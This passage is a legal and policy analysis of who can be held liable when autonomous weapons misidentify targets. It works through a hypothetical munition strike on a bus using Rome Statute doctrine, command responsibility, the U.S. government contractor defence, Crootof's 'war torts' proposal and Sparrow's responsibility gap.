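The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons fits the same pattern. It makes the services responsible for design and testing, and requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to do so with appropriate care. Each duty in the table is reasonable by itself, but those near the bottom depend on somebody having carried out those near the top, and none of them requires the testers to tell the commander what they found.

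### Duties a commander may be unable to carry out

A commander who must answer for the effects of an attack has to be able to estimate them. If the manual for the munitions gives only a detection rate of 70 per cent, the commander cannot tell how many vehicles they will accept by mistake. In the earlier box with 20 enemy vehicles, the munitions accepted about one other vehicle at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and 93 per cent of the accepted targets were correct. At a rate of 1 per cent, they would accept about ten other vehicles, and the share would fall to 59 per cent. The commander could therefore be answering for a risk ten times larger than expected.

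A commander can also lack authority over the weapon. The December draft asked states to ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" that it destroys or disables itself. A munition that shuts down at 18:40 meets the second condition even if nobody can recall it when the refugees arrive at 18:15. The commander is still responsible for its effects during those 25 minutes, although a designer or a superior may have ruled out a recall.

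Rules on changing the software leave a similar gap. Docherty described the draft as assuring that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. An engineer at the vendor could satisfy that rule by changing them in an overnight update without anyone telling the unit. A better rule would require that the person making the change have authority from the chain of command and that the unit confirm the change before the next launch.

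The duty in Trump's memorandum has the same weakness. A commander can make sure that staff don't use a language model to spy on Americans, but can't find out whether its developer embedded an ideological bias during training, because that takes access to the model and people who know how to test it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the U.S. privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's commitment to civil liberties as lip service. Whether or not that is fair, making a field commander accountable for a supplier's training methods would do little to protect civil liberties.

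*Box V* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, concludes more broadly that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control. This is persuasive about blame, since punishing an officer for something he could neither foresee nor prevent teaches the next officer nothing. It is less persuasive about responsibility in the Army's wider sense, because a commander who had no control over an error can still be the right person to stop further launches, report what happened and help the victims. Under doctrine, somebody has to do this at once, while investigators are still working out whether the training data was at fault.

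Armed forces could also object that commanders have always answered for equipment they cannot inspect, just as pilots fly without examining every turbine blade. But engineers certify the engine and the flight manual gives its limits, so investigators can tell whether the pilot exceeded those limits or the engine failed within them. The munitions need similar documentation that gives the error rates for the installed version, the conditions in which testers measured them, and what has changed since. If a commander had that information and sent the munitions into a crowded valley anyway, the commander would clearly be responsible. Without it, investigators may be unable to tell whether the commander took a reckless risk or relied on a weapon that was worse than its makers had claimed.

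## Who can be held legally liable when an autonomous system errs

Suppose that at 18:10, before any refugees come near the box, one of the company commander's munitions destroys a bus and kills 22 civilians. Luggage under a tarpaulin on the roof looked like a turret, and the classifier's score passed the strict threshold for an armoured vehicle. The order excluded wheeled vehicles, and nobody intended to hit a bus. Under Army doctrine, the commander is still responsible for the strike, but a court would have to decide whether a particular person committed a crime or owes the families compensation.

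There is hardly any case law. Bo (2025) reported in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that, as of May 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or any other AI targeting system. Lawyers therefore argue from treaties, trials of officers whose human troops committed crimes, and accidents with cars and aircraft.

### What the commander knew

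The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains the most detailed tests for liability. The United States has not joined the court, so a U.S. officer would normally face a court-martial under U.S. law, but the treaty is a useful guide to what prosecutors would have to prove elsewhere.

Under Article 25, as reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, a person can be liable for committing a crime alone, jointly or through another person, for ordering it, or for deliberately helping someone else commit it. Acting alone fits best here, because the company commander launched the munitions and a munition is not "another person". Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories that would treat the strike as the weapon's own act, but it is simpler to treat launching the weapon as the commander's act,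 as with artillery.

The mental element is much harder to prove. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, the commander must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the ICC reads as virtual certainty. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element. An officer who expects the munitions to hit tanks does not intend to attack a bus. Crootof (2016) therefore warns in *War Torts* that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner without anyone being criminally liable.

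Known error rates complicate this. In the box with 20 enemy vehicles, 93 per cent of the targets accepted at the strict threshold were correct. If the munitions make six attacks and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target is 1 − 0.93⁶, or about 35 per cent. At the loose threshold, where 65 per cent are correct, the same calculation gives about 92 per cent. Neither figure amounts to virtual certainty for a single mission, but a theatre commander who approves 50 such missions at the strict threshold can be practically certain that at least one will hit the wrong vehicle, since the chance that none does is less than one in a billion.

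Knowing that some munitions will hit the wrong target probably wouldn't make the theatre commander guilty of directing attacks against civilians, because he would still want every munition to hit a tank. Anyone who plans a long campaign with human gunners also knows that some will make mistakes. Even so, the officer who knows most reliably that errors will happen may be several levels above the one who launches the weapon.

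Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. ICC judges have held that Article 30 does not cover it, but other rules are broader. Additional Protocol I makes attacking civilians a grave breach if someone does it "wilfully". Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, notes that the Red Cross commentary reads this word as including recklessness, and cites a 2021 article in which Bo analyses the mental element of this crime. The outcome for the bus could therefore depend on which court hears the case:

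| What was in the commander's mind | If the crime requires intent or knowledge | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to destroy the bus | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew that the munition often mistook loaded buses for armour, and that one was due | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Never asked for the test results | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, since this is carelessness about an unknown risk |
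| Read good test results and had no reason to doubt them | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A commander who can watch the attack is more exposed to liability. If he recognises the bus on the screen in time to stop the munition but lets it continue, his knowledge is much easier to prove. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* presents Bo's work on this situation. But nobody can be guilty of failing to recall a munition that cannot be recalled, so a commander who sends munitions into a jammed area gives up a safeguard for civilians and also leaves fewer moments at which a prosecutor could show that he knew.

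### Whether a munition can be a subordinate

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Prosecutors have often used it when they could not prove that a senior officer ordered a crime. For military commanders, Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires effective control over the forces that committed the crime. It also requires that the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in response. The crimes must have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control over those forces.

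"Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, which makes the article attractive to prosecutors in cases like the bus. But the article applies only when a subordinate commits a crime. If the operator recognised the bus and deliberately let the munition strike it, the commander could be liable for ignoring earlier signs that the operator would do such a thing. If the operator also mistook the bus for a tank, no human subordinate has committed a crime, and prosecutors would have to treat the munition as the subordinate.

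Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that they could. They write about software that attacks computer networks, and their main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility and could not communicate with its operators there. They reason that such a weapon, like a soldier, makes decisions of its own inside a system of orders, training, monitoring and correction. Spadaro replies on nearly every element:

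| What Article 28 requires | Buchan and Tsagourias | Spadaro |
|---|---|---|
| Forces under effective control | A commander can direct, restrict, monitor and withdraw the weapon | Commanders do this with every weapon, and effective control is a relationship between people |
| A crime by those forces | A harmful, forbidden act is enough | A crime needs a guilty mind, which a machine cannot have |
| Failure to prevent or repress | The commander can reprogram the weapon, repair it or take it out of service | A commander cannot discipline a machine or send it to a prosecutor |

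Buchan and Tsagourias would set a high standard for what commanders should know. Commanders could not plead that the technology was too complicated for them, and would have to check a weapon's reports instead of trusting them. If a commander failed to install an available software upgrade that better distinguished civilian from military targets, a court might find that the commander should have known the old version was more likely to attack civilians. But the standard is still that of a reasonable commander, who is not expected to predict everything a learning system does or to test every line of code.

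The dispute over command responsibility is mainly about what counts as a "crime". Buchan and Tsagourias see command responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect of duty, so they think a forbidden act is enough to trigger it, even if no one had a guilty mind. They compare the weapon to a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The impairment excuses the soldier but not the commander who failed to prevent the killing. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form intent. She adds that effective control means the ability to carry out a superior's duties, including punishment, so a commander who can never punish the munition never had effective control over it.

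Spadaro has the better reading of the law as it stands. Article 28 makes commanders responsible for "crimes", and Article 22 requires courts to interpret crimes strictly, without extending them by analogy. Buchan and Tsagourias rely heavily on the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which worked under a different statute, and they acknowledge that Article 28 makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes. Their theory also weakens as weapons become more autonomous, because a commander may lack effective control over a highly autonomous one. They answer that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon they could not control, reliably predict or test. That is sensible advice, but it means the commander's real wrong is the decision to launch, and a legislature could punish a reckless launch directly without treating the weapon as a subordinate.

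### The second bus

The law treats a repeated failure differently. Suppose a patrol finds the wreck, and the next evening the company sends the same munitions, running the same software, over the same road. In Spadaro's analysis, a first malfunction puts both the operator and the commander on notice. The commander may have to stop using the system until someone has fixed it. A commander who lets a subordinate launch it anyway could be liable for that person's crime under Article 28 as ordinarily applied, but only if the subordinate has the state of mind the crime requires.

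Even the strike on the second bus might not meet the ICC's test. The operator would know that the munition could mistake a loaded bus for a tank, but not that it would do so that evening. If recklessness is enough, the case against both of them is much stronger. A commander can also breach the law of war without committing an international crime, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains. For example, attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Spadaro points out that neglecting these precautions is not in itself an international crime, although the state may be responsible for it.

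Notice of the fault matters only if it reaches the next person to use the weapon. Under the courts' existing approach, an officer who takes over the company that morning would not be liable for failing to punish the previous day's crime. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree and think a successor who learns of the fault must have the weapon reassessed, reprogrammed or withdrawn. Under either view, a successor who never sees the patrol's report is in much the same position as the first commander.

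### Why designers are hard to prosecute

In 2014 Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, two Australian legal scholars, examined whether developers could be liable for war crimes. Spadaro draws on their work to identify two requirements that could prevent such liability. The law of war must apply when the developer acts, and the developer's conduct must be linked to the armed conflict. An engineer who set the classifier's threshold in peacetime, years before anyone fought over this bridge, may not meet either requirement.

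Timing is becoming less of an obstacle, though. If the vendor retrains the classifier every month during the war on pictures from the front, its engineers are working on a weapon they know is being used in the conflict. But they still lack the required intent. According to *War torts*, programmers, designers and manufacturers are directly liable only if they wilfully contributed to the crime, and an engineer who tries to build an accurate tank detector has not done that. Under Article 25, someone who provides the means for a crime is liable only if they do so for the purpose of facilitating it, which a supplier to a lawful army would rarely do.

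There are also many contributors. Abou-Elias and Mauldin, in *(AI)mageddon*, point out that the error could lie in the sensor, the code, the algorithm or the orders. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person's conduct caused the deaths. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter by Bo, offers a way to narrow this down. A programmer is a plausible defendant if he or she could understand and foresee the risk, and if guarding against it was part of the job. Applied to the bus, that gives different answers for different faults:

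| Why the munition attacked the bus | Is the programmer a plausible defendant? |
|---|---|
| The program handled covered shapes badly, and its designer could have foreseen this | Yes, though intent would still be hard to prove |
| Another firm labelled pictures of loaded buses as armour | Usually not, unless the programmer could have foreseen the errors |
| The operator's display hid the bus | No, because designing the display is normally someone else's job |
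| The enemy altered the munition's software by hacking | Only if the attack was foreseeable and the programmer should have built in a safeguard |
| The classifier reacted to its surroundings in a way nobody could have foreseen | No |

Bo concedes that "programmer" is a simplification for a group that includes developers, data labellers and component makers. The chapter also leaves out people who assist a crime, though some suppliers might fit that category better. The chapter's test bases liability on a person's actual control, which is fairer than blaming everyone who worked on the weapon. But if a firm divides the work finely enough, it could be nobody's job to guard against the whole risk.

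Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a programmer outside the chain of command as a commander only in very exceptional cases. The programmer would have to control how the weapon operates by writing its scenarios in advance, while the officer chose when to use it and relied on the programming without question. They would not treat manufacturers, other developers or the officials who authorise the weapon for military use as commanders. Seixas Nunes, in *Scapegoats!*, objects to the focus on commanders and argues that designers and programmers should be potentially liable for war crimes that their systems commit. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, is concerned with the preparation for war, which international law leaves largely to contractors and military headquarters. He wants law and ethics to regulate that preparation too.

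### Suing the manufacturer

Civil claims do not require proof of a crime, so the families might do better by suing the firm that made the munition for a defective design. In U.S. courts they would run into the government contractor defence. The Supreme Court established it in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the court protected military suppliers from such design claims if three conditions hold:

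- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not

The court reasoned that military design involves trade-offs, for instance between safety and combat performance, and that juries should not second-guess officials' choices through suits against contractors. This reasoning applies less well to a classifier than to a hatch. An official can see from a drawing which way a hatch opens, but nobody individually chose the millions of numerical settings in a trained network. The government may have approved only a performance target, such as a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. A court would have to decide whether that target is a "reasonably precise" specification of the feature that failed, in this case how the munition responds to luggage under a tarpaulin.

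The vendor would lose the defence if it had seen this fault in its own tests and not reported it. Telling the programme office would satisfy the third condition, even if the warning never reached the company commander.

Foreign victims of combat face another barrier. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the highly automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the U.S. government and several firms that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed the claims, holding that the law protects the government and its suppliers from suits over combat against an enemy. If other courts followed that ruling, the families from the bus would probably lose before a judge examined the classifier.

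Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published with a Harvard Law School clinic, found significant obstacles to personal accountability under criminal and civil law. A manufacturer can still lose money if a weapon fails, since the Pentagon may cancel or refuse to renew its contract. That may make the firm more careful, but it does not compensate victims' families.

### What states owe and what armies can do themselves

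A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, and the Rome Statute does not change that. The families would not have to identify the engineer, official or officer at fault, because the state employed or hired them all. A claimant still has to show a breach, and an honest mistake after reasonable precautions may not be one. The families' better argument would be that the army used a munition with a known weakness on a road where loaded buses travel.

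Enforcing the claim is harder. Another state can raise the matter, but relatives usually have no international court to go to, and governments are often immune from suit in national courts. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

Crootof proposes adding a new kind of liability, "war torts", which would make a state liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons even when no individual is criminally at fault. She argues that criminal law is for judging moral guilt, so it is of little use when nobody meant any harm. Domestic law often imposes similar liability for valuable but dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

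War torts would give the people who choose a threshold a financial reason to consider its errors. In the earlier example with 20 enemy vehicles, the system destroyed four more tanks with the loose threshold than with the strict one, but it also hit about nine more wrong vehicles. Suppose each of those vehicles carried two civilians and the state had to pay $200,000 for each death. The extra errors would cost 9 × 2 × $200,000 = $3.6 million, or $900,000 for each extra tank destroyed. A modern tank costs several million dollars, so a government that considered only money would still choose the loose threshold. Compensation at that level would help the families but do little to deter such errors. States would also have to accept the scheme, and those that expect to use the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to do so.

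Laura Dickinson, an American law professor, argues that the debate has overlooked administrative accountability, meaning an armed force's own investigations, reprimands, dismissals and changes of procedure. An armed force can take these measures without proving a war crime. In October 2015 a U.S. gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after its crew mistook the building for one held by the Taliban. The military investigation found breaches of the law of armed conflict, but the Pentagon maintained that there was no war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

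After the bus strike, such an inquiry could probably establish more than a criminal court, because it could examine the threshold, the approval, the software version and the order together. U.S. military law can also punish dereliction of duty through neglect, so a commander who never read the test report could face charges even though there was no war crime. But the armed forces cannot discipline a vendor's employees, and they would be investigating themselves, often in secret. Médecins Sans Frontières called for an independent international inquiry after Kunduz for much the same reason.

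### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what sufficiently autonomous weapons do. The programmer cannot be blamed for choices the system was built to make for itself, at least if the programmer disclosed its limits. The commander could neither predict nor control those choices. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

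Sparrow had in mind a more sophisticated machine than the munition that hit the bus. His machine would act for reasons of its own, a little like a child soldier who is independent enough to make real decisions but not responsible for them. The munition only misclassified a shape. Someone might have prevented the strike by collecting the training pictures, testing the munition on loaded buses or checking the timetable, so some human conduct does explain it.

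The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that human error leaves the same gap in criminal liability. In his view, a soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, and lawyers already accept such deaths as accidents. He thinks the gap would matter only if autonomous weapons made it larger, and he expects them to identify targets more accurately than people do.

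Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but not that it is inevitable. Armed forces seldom publish how often their people hit the wrong target, so nobody can check whether machines do better. People and software also contribute to the same error, as when an analyst relies on a classifier that other people trained. She suspects that the word "mistake" often hides failures in how an army organises its targeting. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of an analyst who blames the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, and a commander who trusted the analyst's information. Even without AI, each can believe that someone else was at fault.

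Heller's comparison is fair for a single strike. A young gunner who misjudged a bus at dusk would probably not go to prison, and it would be odd to demand a conviction just because software made the same error. But unlike the gunner's mistake, the classifier's fault is present in every copy of the munition. If nobody has a duty to find and correct it, another company may hit another bus. Accountability can therefore prevent repeated errors more often with software than with individual soldiers, although an investigation can do this without a conviction.

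Others try to close the responsibility gap by identifying a person who can be held responsible. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses a survey by the legal scholar Neha Jain of existing doctrines that might apply to the commander. Devitt proposes an advance control directive in which commanders accept responsibility beforehand, but she would not blame a commander who was coerced or could not have foreseen the strike.

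### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish predicts that blame will still fall on someone, usually the person nearest to the accident. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash and protect the passengers. She argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can bear the legal and moral responsibility for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

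In some of the aviation cases that Bo discusses, automated systems took over more and more of the flying while responsibility stayed focused on the pilot. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 looks similar. One of Uber's test cars was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly streaming television on a phone. U.S. safety investigators found failings by both the driver and the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

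The Tempe case shows that one person's inattention is easier to prosecute than a company's design decisions, but it does not prove that Vasquez was blameless, since watching the road was her job. Elish bases her argument on selected accidents, which can show how blame shifts to operators but not how often.

In the bus case, the munition's operator is the obvious crumple zone. The operator had perhaps 12 seconds to act and a small picture to judge from, showing a vehicle that the software had already classified as armour. International criminal law would protect the operator quite well, because it requires intent or knowledge from junior soldiers as much as from generals. Elish's prediction is more worrying for military disciplinary inquiries, which can punish ordinary carelessness. An investigator can easily write that the operator "failed to abort", but may need months and the vendor's cooperation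 to establish why the classifier's confidence was so high.

### Whether liability follows authority

If liability followed authority, it would move towards designers and officials as they settled more tactical questions before the battle. Corn wanted criminal liability to shift in this way to the officials who approve a weapon. For the bus, the present law looks more like this:

| Who | Influence on the strike | Likely legal exposure |
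|---|---|---|
| Programmers | How the classifier treats covered shapes | Very little without intent |
| Vendor | What it tested and disclosed | Strong protection in U.S. courts, but contracts at risk |
| Approving officials | What error rate to accept, and in which places | Discipline, if an inquiry reaches that far |
| Company commander | The road, the hour and the limits | Discipline; a criminal charge if there is proof of intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness |
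| Operator | A few seconds in which to stop it | Discipline |
| State | All of the above, through the people it employs or hires | Responsible for any breach, but hard to sue |

So although authority shifts to the designers, criminal liability mostly stays with people close to the attack, and even they are rarely guilty. Part of the reason is that criminal courts look for the required knowledge in one person, but knowledge about a modern weapon is divided among many. In the bus case, the vendor might have known that roof luggage causes classification errors, the testers that they had flown no trials over loaded buses, and the commander that a bus comes through at about 18:10. None of them alone would have known enough to expect the strike, and a court could not convict anyone by combining what the three knew.

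The contractor defence protects the vendor only when the government approved the relevant design, so in that respect it follows authority. But the government is usually immune, so the liability largely disappears instead of moving to the officials who approved it. It would be fairer to protect the vendor only if the state accepted the claim in its place, which is roughly what war torts would do.

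Criminal law is probably the wrong tool for most errors by autonomous systems. According to the Asser Institute's *In or out of control?*, Bo considers criminal responsibility a last resort and warns that overemphasizing it could hold back technology that might reduce civilian casualties. Engineers who faced prison for every misclassification might also stop recording the classifier's faults. It would make more sense to reserve prosecution for people who conceal a known fault or knowingly use a faulty weapon.

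That works only if warnings reach the people who launch the weapon. A company commander who had heard about the roof luggage could keep the munitions away from the road until the evening bus had gone.
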